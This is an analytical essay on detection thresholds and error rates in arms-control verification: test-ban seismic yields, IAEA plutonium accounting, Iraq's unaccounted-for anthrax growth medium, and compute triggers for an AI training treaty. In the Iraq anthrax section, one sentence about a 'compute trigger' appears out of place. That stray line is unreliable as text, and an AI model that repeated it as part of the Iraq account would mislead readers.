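Garbin's figures can be put into the Livermore formulas to calculate how many violations monitors would miss if they accepted a 5 percent risk of falsely accusing a country after one test. At a limit of 150 kilotons, they would miss about 2 percent of tests at twice the limit. At 10 kilotons, they would miss 61 percent. If the treaty confined testing to an area of about 70 square kilometers, the typical error for small tests would fall to a factor of 1.40, and the share of missed violations to 34 percent. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Garbin left out estimates that were wrong by more than a factor of four.

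But doubling a 10-kiloton limit adds only 10 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a given uncertainty factor almost certainly matters less at lower limits because it covers a much narrower range of yields. Whether that is right depends on what a country could gain from the extra kilotons, which is a question about SV rather than seismology.

### Choosing the significant violation

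Bradford and Sokkappa leave SV to the user, who may take both military and political considerations into account. The user also has to decide how many tests at that yield would be significant. These choices largely determine how accurate the monitoring has to be, and the model can calculate the answer directly. If Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the largest acceptable F is given by

ln F = 1.96 × ln(SV/T) / (a − b)

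where a = Φ⁻¹([1 − P(false accusation)]^(1/n)) and b = Φ⁻¹([P(missed violation)]^(1/x)).

Suppose officials will accept a 5 percent chance of each error under the 150-kiloton treaty. If one 300-kiloton test is a significant violation and the other side conducts one compliant test, F can be at most 1.51. With ten compliant tests, it can be at most 1.38. If officials instead consider a single 200-kiloton test significant, F can be at most 1.19 even with one compliant test. CORRTEX, with a claimed F of 1.3, would not meet that limit, but radiochemical analysis, the standard for checking other methods, would, with an F of about 1.1.

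The requirement is much looser for a sustained program of illegal tests. If a violation would be significant only after ten tests at 300 kilotons, an F of 2 is enough, even with ten compliant tests in the comparison. The decision line is still 372 kilotons, and each illegal test still has a 73 percent chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all ten is only 4 percent.

This largely explains why Nixon's officials, who worried about a sustained program, could accept a factor of two when Reagan's wanted 1.3. In *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, Cochran (1990), a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, told the Senate intelligence committee that a factor of two had seemed adequate in 1974 partly because designers can certify a warhead without testing it at full yield. He called greater accuracy "completely unnecessary for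 national security" and complained that nobody had produced a credible technical analysis to justify it. The complaint is persuasive because a demand for an F of 1.3 implies a claim about SV, and its supporters should have been able to say what a country would gain from one test at 200 or 300 kilotons.

Bradford and Sokkappa promised decision makers "rational, defensible analyses". The arithmetic is defensible, but the formulas do not constrain the choice of SV, so an official who already prefers a particular monitoring system can pick one that makes that system look necessary.

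### When to make an accusation

The last part of the model gives up on a fixed error rate and asks which decision line has the best expected outcome. The user supplies c, the prior probability that the other side complies, and a value for each of four outcomes: accepted compliance (AC), false accusation (FA), challenged violation (CV) and missed violation (MV). The expected value is

c × [AC × (1 − P(false accusation)) + FA × P(false accusation)] + (1 − c) × [CV × (1 − P(missed violation)) + MV × P(missed violation)]

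The program tries different decision lines until it finds the one with the highest expected value. For a single test, the reasoning behind the answer is fairly simple. Let p be the probability of a violation once the yield estimate has arrived. Making an accusation has an expected value of p × CV + (1 − p) × FA, and staying silent has p × MV + (1 − p) × AC. Comparing the two, which O'Neill describes as standard decision analysis, leads to an accusation when

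p > (AC − FA) / [(AC − FA) + (CV − MV)]

AC − FA is the loss from a false accusation, and CV − MV is the loss from a missed violation. If the two losses are equal, monitors should accuse when a violation is more likely than not. If the loss from a false accusation is three times as large, they should wait until they are 75 percent sure of a violation.

The probability p depends on the prior as well as the estimate. Combining the two with Bayes' rule, and assuming the same F at both yields, gives the best decision line for one test:

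DL = √(T × SV) × K^(s²/ln(SV/T)), where K = [c/(1 − c)] × [(AC − FA)/(CV − MV)]

Two hypothetical officials both assign 100 to accepted compliance, 60 to a challenged violation, 40 to a false accusation and 0 to a missed violation. Either error therefore lowers the value by 60 points compared with a correct judgment. The first official puts the chance that the Soviet Union complies at 50 percent, and the second puts it at 90 percent. With F at 2, the first official's best line is 212 kilotons, and the second's is 315.

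An estimate of 250 kilotons is about 2.5 times as likely to come from a 300-kiloton test as from a 150-kiloton one. If both officials receive this estimate and read the seismic data correctly, the first should now believe that a violation is 71 percent likely and make an accusation. The second should put the probability at 22 percent and stay silent, unless a missed violation would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a false accusation.

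A real government has both kinds of official. *Decision framework for evaluating compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (Judd, Strait, Younker and colleagues, 1988), an earlier Livermore study, lists the judgments a decision maker has to supply, including the probability of Soviet violations and the relative values of correct and incorrect responses. The formula needs one number for each. If agencies can't agree on those numbers, they won't agree on a decision line, though the calculation may show them which number they disagree about.

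### A violator who adapts to the decision line

The expected-utility calculation treats the probability of compliance as a fixed input. But a government considering a violation will respond to its chances of getting caught, as in O'Neill's game, and those chances depend on where the decision line is set.

The second official set a high line of 315 kilotons because cheating seemed unlikely, but a line that high can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose the Soviet leadership values an undetected violation at 100, accepted compliance at 60, a challenged violation at 20 and a false accusation at 0. With the line at 315, a 300-kiloton test goes undetected 56 percent of the time. Complying is then worth about 59 to the leadership and violating about 64, so it violates.

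*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991), a follow-up from Livermore, lets the inspected country respond in this way. In the same example, the leadership complies as long as the line is between about 130 and 294 kilotons. Above 294, too many violations escape accusation. Below 130, monitors accuse a compliant country after about two-thirds of its tests at the limit, so it gains little by complying. False accusations can therefore weaken deterrence as well as damage relations.

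Within that range, monitors do best with the highest line that still deters, just under 294. They would make a false accusation after about 3 percent of tests at the limit. Nearly half of all 300-kiloton tests would escape accusation, but the leadership would not conduct any. Weissenberger points out that with a line this close to the point where deterrence fails, a small mistake can lead the other side to violate the treaty, and suggests leaving a margin. The monitors also have to keep making accusations as promised, though they will be tempted to stop because every accusation will be false once they have deterred all violations.

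This reasoning applies only to a country that monitors can deter. Weissenberger adds two other types: one that always complies and one that always violates. If the other side is probably one of these, the line no longer affects its behavior much, and monitors should go back to something like the expected-utility rule. Even a small chance of a deterrable country can make monitoring worthwhile, however. With the officials' values above, and no chance that the country always violates, a line just under 294 is better than accepting every test automatically if there is more than about a 2 percent chance that the country is deterrable. (This ignores the cost of the monitoring itself.)

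Bradford and Sokkappa did allow for one kind of adaptation, hiding the size of an explosion. A bomb in a large underground cavity sends out weaker seismic waves, so the program uses the bomb's apparent yield instead of its actual yield. Under a 10-kiloton limit, a 20-kiloton test that looked like a 10-kiloton one would be indistinguishable from a legal test. A line with a 5 percent risk of a false accusation would miss that violation 95 percent of the time.

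### Errors that all point the same way

Both formulas raise a probability to the power of the number of tests, which is correct only if the errors are independent from test to test. They also assume that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. The uncertainty about Soviet tests met neither condition before calibration, because most of it came from the bias correction. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, analysts had accounted for this uncertainty by inflating the random error.

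If the entire factor of two came from one error shared by every test, repeated testing would raise neither the chance of a false accusation nor the chance of catching a violator. With the line at 268 kilotons, ten compliant tests would carry a 5 percent chance of at least one false accusation instead of 40 percent. With the line at 372, a country that tested ten times at 300 kilotons would escape detection 73 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. Assuming independence therefore overstates both how quickly false accusations accumulate and how safely monitors can rely on catching a repeat offender. The second mistake is more worrying, because a factor of two was supposed to be good enough to detect a sustained program.

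The results are worse if the monitors' conversion formula is known to be biased. With the halved correction of 1977, a legal test at 150 kilotons may typically have looked like one of about 270. With F at 2 and the line at 268, monitors would falsely accuse a country after about half of its tests at the limit, instead of the intended 5 percent. If they then reduced the random error to a factor of 1.3 without correcting the bias, the line recommended under the model would fall to 187 kilotons. They would then make a false accusation after more than 99 percent of those tests, because the estimates would cluster tightly around the wrong yield.

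## Material balances in nuclear safeguards and in Iraq

Inspectors can also look for a violation by adding up what went into a factory and subtracting what came out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this method, called a material balance, to check that nobody has taken plutonium from a civilian plant, with a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. In the 1990s UN inspectors used it to calculate an upper limit on how much anthrax Iraq could have made, but they attached no probability to that limit. American leaders later spoke of such limits as if they were actual stockpiles.

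### Measuring missing plutonium

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or into a bomb. The operator periodically takes a physical inventory, usually once a year, and compares it with the books. The gap between the two is material unaccounted for (MUF), which the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* defines as

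MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

If a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,500, ships 7,400 and ends the year with 580, its MUF is 20 kilograms.

In a store of sealed containers, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. In a plant that handles liquids and powders, it almost never is, because every measurement has an error and plutonium sticks to equipment or leaves with the waste. A government could take small amounts and attribute the loss to measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". IAEA inspectors look for the loss of one significant quantity, the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, that is 8 kilograms.

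### The 3.3 standard deviation rule

Suppose the MUF of an honest plant follows a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation σ. The agency must choose how large a MUF will trigger an alarm. In the 1970s, the agency's advisory group settled on a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

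Five percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its center, so the threshold has to be 1.645σ. If somebody removes an amount L, the curve keeps its shape but moves up until its center is at L. To have 95 percent of the moved curve above the threshold, its center must be another 1.645σ higher:

L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

The agency can therefore reliably detect only losses of at least 3.3 standard deviations. In the Livermore model's terms, the threshold is the decision line, and L is the smallest violation that monitors can detect at the agreed error rates.

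In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied this rule to the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) gives the plant's planned capacity as 800 tons of used fuel a year, containing up to 8 tons of plutonium. Miller assumed a measurement error of 1 percent and one inventory a year, and calculated that the smallest reliably detectable loss was 246 kilograms, more than 30 significant quantities. That result implies a throughput of about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium a year, a standard deviation of 75 kilograms and an alarm threshold of 123 kilograms. The chance of an alarm depends on how much plutonium is missing.

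| Plutonium removed in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 40 kg (five) | 13% |
| 123 kg (about 15) | 50% |
| 246 kg (about 31) | 95% |

The theft of enough plutonium for a bomb would barely change the odds of an alarm. A theft of 246 kilograms would have a 95 percent chance of triggering one. Lyman describes that figure as the amount a diversion must exceed before anyone can be 95 percent certain that it happened, which isn't quite right, because the chance that an alarm reflects a real theft also depends on how common thefts are.

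If the agency lowered the alarm threshold enough to catch 95 percent of 8-kilogram thefts with the same instruments, it would also raise a false alarm in about 94 percent of years without a theft.

More frequent inventories would help detect smaller losses, since less plutonium passes through the plant between them. With monthly inventories, Miller's formula gives a detectable loss of about 20 kilograms per month. But twelve independent tests a year would produce at least one false alarm 46 percent of the time at a plant that diverted nothing. An error common to all the inventories, such as one from a badly calibrated tank, would also reduce the benefit of taking them more often.

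The agency acknowledged that it could not meet the 8-kilogram goal at large plants, and for a time it used a looser target based on what its instruments could detect. It appears to have dropped that target by 1991. Lyman suggests that this may have been a way to hide how poor the accounting was. He argues for a higher detection probability even if it means more false alarms, as people have accepted at airports since the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the comparison understates the burden, because a false alarm usually takes minutes to clear up at an airport and can take years at a plutonium plant.

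### What happens before an accusation

Under standard safeguards agreements, the agency reports the amount of MUF for each accounting area and the limits of that figure's accuracy. It can report a large MUF without accusing anyone of theft, and it does not have to establish who took any missing material or why. Inspectors and the operator first look for mistakes in the records, plutonium left in the equipment and measurement errors. If they cannot resolve the problem, the agency's director general can take it to the 35-country Board of Governors, which decides whether a country has broken its agreement and can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

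Lyman gives the example of a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, Japan, where MUF had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator believed plutonium powder had stuck inside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. An instrument built to measure the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kilograms, so the agency could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The agency asked the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator resisted.

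The Nuclear Control Institute, a private group in Washington, then made the discrepancy public. The operator shut the plant down and spent $100 million cleaning out the old boxes and installing new ones. By November 1996 it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kilograms.

Japan benefited from a good deal of patience. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, quoted the physicist Jinzaburo Takagi asking why Japan could "get away with this" when other countries criticized North Korea over smaller amounts. The cases were not equal, because North Korea had also refused to let inspectors into two suspect sites. But Takagi had a point, because an agreed false-alarm rate determines only when an alarm goes off, and governments' responses still depend on whom they already suspect.

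An alarm can also correctly indicate a loss when nobody has stolen anything. At Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium, which stayed inside the plant. In March 2005, eight months after the leak began, the plant's safeguards staff noticed that the measured amount was less than what should have arrived.

Sometimes the follow-up produces an explanation that is hard to check. In January 2003 Japan admitted that over 25 years the Tokai reprocessing plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium than it should have received. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kilograms to liquid waste, 29 to radioactive decay and 12 to discarded fuel cladding, leaving 59 unaccounted for. Lyman questions how Japan could know these figures so precisely, given the difficulty of measuring plutonium in waste.

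This procedure protects honest operators but is much too slow to stop a dishonest one. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, and it estimates that a country could turn pure plutonium compounds into bomb components in one to three weeks. The glove-box dispute lasted more than two years after it became public.

### How much anthrax Iraq could have made

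After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Iraq eventually declared that it had made 8,445 liters of concentrated anthrax and had secretly destroyed all of it in 1991. It had few records to support either statement. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose job was to verify Iraq's declarations, tried to check them against Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrients that bacteria need to multiply. Iraq had imported more than 40 tons of it.

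The commission's final accounting, in UNSCOM (1999), started with known imports and subtracted what Iraq claimed to have used or lost and what inspectors had destroyed in 1996. The remainder was the minimum amount unaccounted for.

| Growth medium | Minimum unaccounted for | What it could have made | Iraq's declared production of that agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 460 kg | 1,200 liters of botulinum toxin | 19,180 liters |
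| Thioglycollate broth | 80 kg | No figure given | – |
| Yeast extract | 520 kg | 26,000 liters of anthrax | 8,445 liters |
| Peptone | 1,100 kg | 5,500 liters of *Clostridium perfringens* | 340 liters |

For its anthrax figure, the commission assumed 20 grams of yeast extract per liter. Iraq had declared using 185 kilograms for its 8,445 liters, or 22 grams per liter, so the two yields were close. With a compute trigger, the uncertain part is the yield, meaning how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

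The missing yeast extract would yield 26,000 liters of anthrax only under the pessimistic assumptions that all of it existed, none of it spoiled and Iraq used it all for anthrax. Iraq also needed yeast extract for its other agents. Making the full amounts of botulinum toxin and *Clostridium perfringens* in the table, in the proportions Iraq declared, would have consumed about 290 of the 520 kilograms. The rest would have made about 11,500 liters of anthrax, less than half the maximum. Adding up the maximums in the table therefore counts some of the yeast extract twice.

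The 520-kilogram shortfall was uncertain. Iraq had already opened most of the yeast extract containers that the inspectors destroyed in 1996, and some had wrong or duplicate labels. Iraq's figures implied that the destroyed containers held about 4,900 kilograms. A 10 percent error in estimating their contents would account for almost the entire shortfall.

UNSCOM thought the true gap in growth medium was probably much larger than 520 kilograms, because it had made generous assumptions about the containers and knew that Iraq had understated its imports. It concluded that nobody could verify the material balance.

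UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), re-examined the evidence in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003). It reported that UNSCOM had estimated Iraq's possible total anthrax production at 15,000 to 25,000 liters based on growth medium, and at 22,000 to 39,000 liters based on equipment. The 25,000-liter figure includes the amount Iraq declared, while the 26,000 liters in the 1999 table would have been in addition to that amount. The two figures were easy to confuse because they are so close.

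UNMOVIC's own estimate began with the fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow. If Iraq had run them at full capacity in the first two weeks of January 1991, it could have made another 7,000 liters of anthrax. This would have required only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, 2 percent of the 7,070 kilograms that Iraq declared buying. UNMOVIC noted that this amount was within the margin of uncertainty and advised against pressing Iraq further about yeast extract, because the answers were unlikely to make the balance more precise.

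UNMOVIC nevertheless found a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 liters of anthrax had survived and might still exist. Growth medium was only a small part of its case. UNMOVIC based the figure partly on undisclosed information, which it considered credible, that Iraq had moved anthrax to remote sites during the war. The figure also roughly matches the 3,400 liters Iraq said remained after it filled its weapons, plus the estimated 7,000.

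### From "could have produced" to "has"

At first, official summaries mostly described what Iraq could have produced. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities* stated that Iraq had possessed enough growth medium for over 16,000 liters of anthrax beyond what it had acknowledged. That figure is the top of UNSCOM's range minus the amount Iraq had declared.

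A UK Parliament briefing repeated a Foreign Office claim, attributed to UNSCOM, that 17 tonnes of growth medium were unaccounted for. The minimum amounts in the 1999 table add up to only 2.16 tonnes. Iraq had declared using about 13 tonnes of these four media to make its agents, so the 17 tonnes may have included material that Iraq had already offered an explanation for.

In a speech on 7 October 2002, President Bush said that Iraq had admitted making more than 30,000 liters of anthrax and other agents, and that inspectors had concluded it had "likely produced two to four times that amount". In the next sentence, he called this "a massive stockpile", treating past production as present possession. He also presented possible production as likely, since UNSCOM had assessed that Iraq *could* have produced at least twice as much botulinum toxin and three times as much anthrax as it declared.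 Most of the declared 30,000 liters was botulinum toxin, which UNMOVIC later judged unlikely to have kept much of its potency after so many years.

Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, was more careful. In January 2003 he told the Security Council that there were strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some of it, and that it "might still exist". *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*, part of the British inquiry into the war, recounts that Blix also had a new reason for suspicion. Iraq's latest declaration left out enough growth medium to make about 5,000 liters of anthrax, and the renumbered pages suggested that the omission was deliberate. Iraq restored the figure in February and said that it had counted the material as lost.

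On 5 February, Secretary of State Colin Powell correctly told the council that UNSCOM estimated Iraq *could* have produced 25,000 liters of anthrax, but he then said there could be no doubt that Saddam Hussein had biological weapons. He based that certainty on both the growth medium and intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories, much of it from an Iraqi defector who had invented the story.

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2003) reported that Security Council members seemed to agree that Iraq had not fully cooperated, but they disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war. On 7 March, in a statement published by the Acronym Institute, Blix said that inspectors had so far found no underground facilities for making or storing chemical or biological weapons. The invasion began on 20 March.

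The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched the country for banned weapons. Its final report, issued in 2004 under Charles Duelfer, described no stockpile of anthrax. The group judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agents in 1991 and 1992, although it could not document that all of them were gone. It found no direct evidence of a new biological weapons program after 1996. Iraqi scientists told the group that they had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and had been too afraid of him to tell the inspectors.

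### Why the inspectors distrusted Iraq

The inspectors had good reason to expect the worst, because the same method had already helped expose a real weapons program that Iraq at first denied ever having. According to the Federation of American Scientists, in autumn 1994 UNSCOM's review of Iraq's equipment and growth medium strengthened its suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam made biological weapons. Iraq admitted large-scale production in July 1995. After the head of its weapons industries defected in August, it also admitted putting the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

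Inspectors had earlier made the opposite mistake. UNSCOM acknowledged that in its first years it had reported favorably on Iraq's compliance, generally because it took Iraq's declarations at face value, and that it later had to withdraw those conclusions.

Iraq had also falsified the accounts. Its officials drew up false papers showing that growth medium used in the weapons program had gone to hospitals in areas where there had been riots, so that nobody could trace it. They claimed that thieves had taken some of the rest from a school, which UNSCOM thought was probably untrue. Iraq appeared to have chosen its declared loss of 705 kilograms of peptone to bring the balance to zero.

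The burden of proof was on Iraq as well. The Security Council had required Iraq to disclose everything and the inspectors to verify it. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that it still had banned weapons or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused, arguing that reversing the burden of proof would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information.

The failure to prove that the anthrax was gone justified withholding a certificate of compliance and continuing inspections, but it did not prove that Iraq still had the anthrax. Uncertain seismic estimates likewise did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken its treaty.

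### What an error rate would have added

Applying the 3.3 standard deviation rule requires the standard deviation of the material balance, which UNSCOM and UNMOVIC did not give for yeast extract. Iraq declared buying 7,070 kilograms. If the standard deviation were 2 percent of that amount, or 141 kilograms, the alarm threshold at a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be 233 kilograms, and a shortfall of 520 kilograms would be well above it. If the standard deviation were 5 percent, the threshold would be 582 kilograms, and the same shortfall would not set off an alarm. Governments therefore had no way to tell whether 520 kilograms was a large discrepancy or an ordinary one.

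A reliable error rate would have been hard to calculate because forged records do not produce normally distributed errors. Even a justified alarm would have shown only that growth medium was missing. To conclude that Iraq had anthrax, governments would still have needed evidence that it had used the medium to grow anthrax and had kept what it grew.

UNMOVIC had a follow-up procedure that listed what Iraq could do to resolve each issue, partly to protect Iraq from new demands once it had met the first ones. For anthrax, the first item was to hand over any remaining stocks or provide evidence that they had been destroyed. Iraq had no anthrax stockpile to hand over and few records of destroying one, whereas the operator at Tokai could open its glove boxes and recover the plutonium.

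*Iraq destroys six more banned missiles, to give UN VX and anthrax* (UN News, 2003) reported in early March that Iraq would soon propose a way to verify the quantities of VX and anthrax it had destroyed. Iraq had already suggested examining the disposal site with advanced technology, but UNMOVIC doubted that this would resolve the issue. Inspectors left Iraq later that month with the quantities still unverified.

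## How the chosen quantile moves a compute trigger

An agency can calculate an error rate for a compute trigger if it states how uncertain it is about efficiency, though nobody calculated one for Iraq's missing yeast extract. Training compute corresponds to seismic magnitude in the test-ban dispute, capability to yield, and the efficiency multiplier to the bias correction.

### From a quantile to a trigger

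As before, the agency divides the capability line by the multiplier it assumes. Write K for the line, E for a developer's actual multiplier and E_q for the multiplier at quantile q. The agency then flags any run above

compute trigger = K / E_q

The example at the start of this analysis allowed only four possible multipliers. Real estimates range over several powers of ten, so a bell curve on a logarithmic scale is a better description, as it was for seismic yields. If m is the median multiplier and s is the standard deviation of its base-10 logarithm, then

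E_q = m × 10^(z × s)

where z is the distance from the center of a standard bell curve to the chosen quantile. It is 0 for the median, 1.28 for the 90 percent quantile, 1.64 for 95 percent and 2.33 for 99 percent. We'll call s the spread. Because z and s multiply each other, caution is cheap for an agency that knows efficiency well and very expensive for one that doesn't.

### A worked example

All the inputs here are invented. The capability line is 10^26 FLOP by the reference method. The median multiplier is 10, with a spread of 0.5, so one standard deviation is a factor of about 3.2. Training run sizes follow a bell curve on a log scale, with a median of 10^24 FLOP and a spread of 0.7, and efficiency doesn't depend on run size. With these inputs, about 12 percent of runs cross the capability line.

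| Quantile | Multiplier the agency assumes | Compute trigger (FLOP) | Dangerous runs missed | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent (median) | 10 | 10^25 | 56% | 3% | 29% |
| 90 percent | 44 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10% | 22% | 64% |
| 95 percent | 66 | 1.5 × 10^24 | 5% | 32% | 71% |
| 99 percent | 146 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 0.7% | 54% | 79% |

Out of 1,000 runs, the median trigger flags 77, of which 54 crossed the line. The 95 percent trigger flags 400, of which 117 crossed it. Moving from the median to the 95 percent trigger adds about four false alarms for each extra dangerous run caught. Moving from 95 to 99 percent catches only five more dangerous runs and adds 187 false alarms, or nearly 40 for each extra run caught.

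The median trigger misses so many dangerous runs because many of them come from developers who are better than average and need less than 10^25 FLOP.

### What a 95 percent bound guarantees

A trigger's quantile can differ from its detection rate. In the table, the trigger set at the median, or 50 percent quantile, catches 44 percent of dangerous runs. The 95 percent trigger happens to catch about 95 percent of them, so an official could easily mistake the quantile for the detection rate.

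The quantile describes multipliers. With a 95 percent bound, a run just below the trigger has a 5 percent chance of having crossed the line, and smaller runs have a lower chance. The number of dangerous runs the trigger misses also depends on how many runs of each size developers carry out, which the quantile does not measure.

If typical runs were ten times smaller, with a median of 10^23 FLOP, and nothing else changed, only 1 percent of runs would cross the line, and the same 95 percent trigger would miss 22 percent of them. When most runs are small, the few that cross tend to do so because of an unusually large multiplier, which the bound leaves out. A treaty meant to detect 95 percent of violations therefore needs estimates of both run sizes and efficiency.

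### A developer that knows its own multiplier

So far the developers have chosen their run sizes without considering the trigger, but a violator would take it into account. It can train with just under K/E_q operations and reach an effective compute of about K × E/E_q, which is above the line only if its own multiplier, E, is higher than E_q.

Under the 95 percent trigger, one developer in twenty can cross the line without being flagged. If only developers that know they will escape detection try, the agency misses every violation, although there are few of them. The table's miss rates are of little use for assessing this kind of opponent. The risk depends on how many developers can cross the line while staying under the trigger, and how far past it they can go. A developer at the 99th percentile could reach 2.2 × 10^26 while staying under the 95 percent trigger, and 1.5 × 10^27, about fifteen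 times the line, under the median trigger.

The seismic analogy understates the problem, because a developer can work to raise its multiplier, whereas the Soviet Union could not change the rock under Kazakhstan. If a violator with otherwise ordinary prospects found a way to triple its efficiency, its chance of exceeding the agency's 95 percent bound would rise from 5 percent to about 24 percent, though the agency would still call it a 95 percent bound.

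Developers also know much more about their methods than outsiders do, and they have commercial reasons to keep it that way. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too, which is one reason to doubt that a violator could plan very precisely.

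### How fast efficiency improves

An agency can take its median and spread from published research, most of which estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. For some time the standard estimate was a factor of three a year. A team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published that figure in 2024 after fitting a statistical model to language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now gives that factor a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64, and acknowledges that the statistical model wrongly assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any one time.

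Other estimates were close to threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of about threefold that researchers derived from the falling price of using AI models. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the intervals are so wide that almost any two estimates would agree.

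Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, raised the central estimate to about sixfold. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe isolates k, which averaged 0.168 across three generations of Llama models. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or 5.9, each year.

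The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family implies growth of fourfold a year and the Llama 3.1 family implies twentyfold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Over two years, fourfold growth divides a trigger by 16 and twentyfold divides it by 400. Ho and colleagues also used a simpler method, measuring how much less compute later models used than earlier ones with similar scores. The estimated reductions ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.

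### The dispute over catch-up

That simpler method measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The method's most determined advocate is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has drafted a treaty with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track how the smallest training run that had reached a given score on an index of ten benchmarks shrank over time. Across a series of scores, the median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

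The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The highest rate included a roughly tenfold drop within about a week, when Anthropic released a more efficient model just after xAI's Grok 3. That drop almost certainly doesn't reflect a tenfold improvement in the field's methods.

A critic who replied to the full post blamed Grok 3 and one of the Llama models for the high average. The analyst removed both, but the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the objection. Two other objections are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes newer models look better than they are. Reasoning models also get high scores by using more computation for each answer, which training compute does not include.

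The analyst and the critic disagreed less than the headline suggested. When asked for forecasts, the analyst predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold within a year, and the critic predicted about 13-fold. Both predictions are well above the old threefold figure.

Whether a treaty should use the catch-up rate depends on whether anyone has already crossed its line. Once a model above the line exists, other developers can train smaller models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example that kept 97 percent of a model's capability for 3 percent of the original compute. But distillation needs a teacher. It cannot take a developer past the best model that exists, so a treaty that stopped everyone short of the line could use a less pessimistic rate than one that came too late. (It would also have to stop anyone from crossing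 the line in secret and sharing the model.)

### Savings that grow with the size of the run

These estimates all assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption by training small models with and without particular improvements. The biggest improvement was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one.

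At small scale, all the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could identify produced a combined gain of less than 100-fold. The 2024 estimate of threefold a year had implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The researchers traced most of the gap to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, two changes whose benefits grow with scale. However, Epoch AI points out that their experiments were very small, using at most 10^18 FLOP, and that they extrapolated from these to 10^23.

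If this is right, E is no longer a single number for each developer, and an agency that measures multipliers on large runs will set its trigger too low. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an admittedly made-up example in which one technique saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. In the worked example, suppose the multipliers hold at 10^25 FLOP and shrink by 37 percent with every tenfold reduction in compute. The 95 percent trigger then rises from 1.5 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^24. This increase is modest, but it would spare many harmless runs, because most runs fall between those two values.

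A developer's multiplier also depends on the reference method. A modern developer's multiplier keeps growing with the size of its runs when measured against an LSTM, but may hardly change when measured against a recent Transformer. A treaty that relies on multipliers would therefore benefit from naming a recent reference method.

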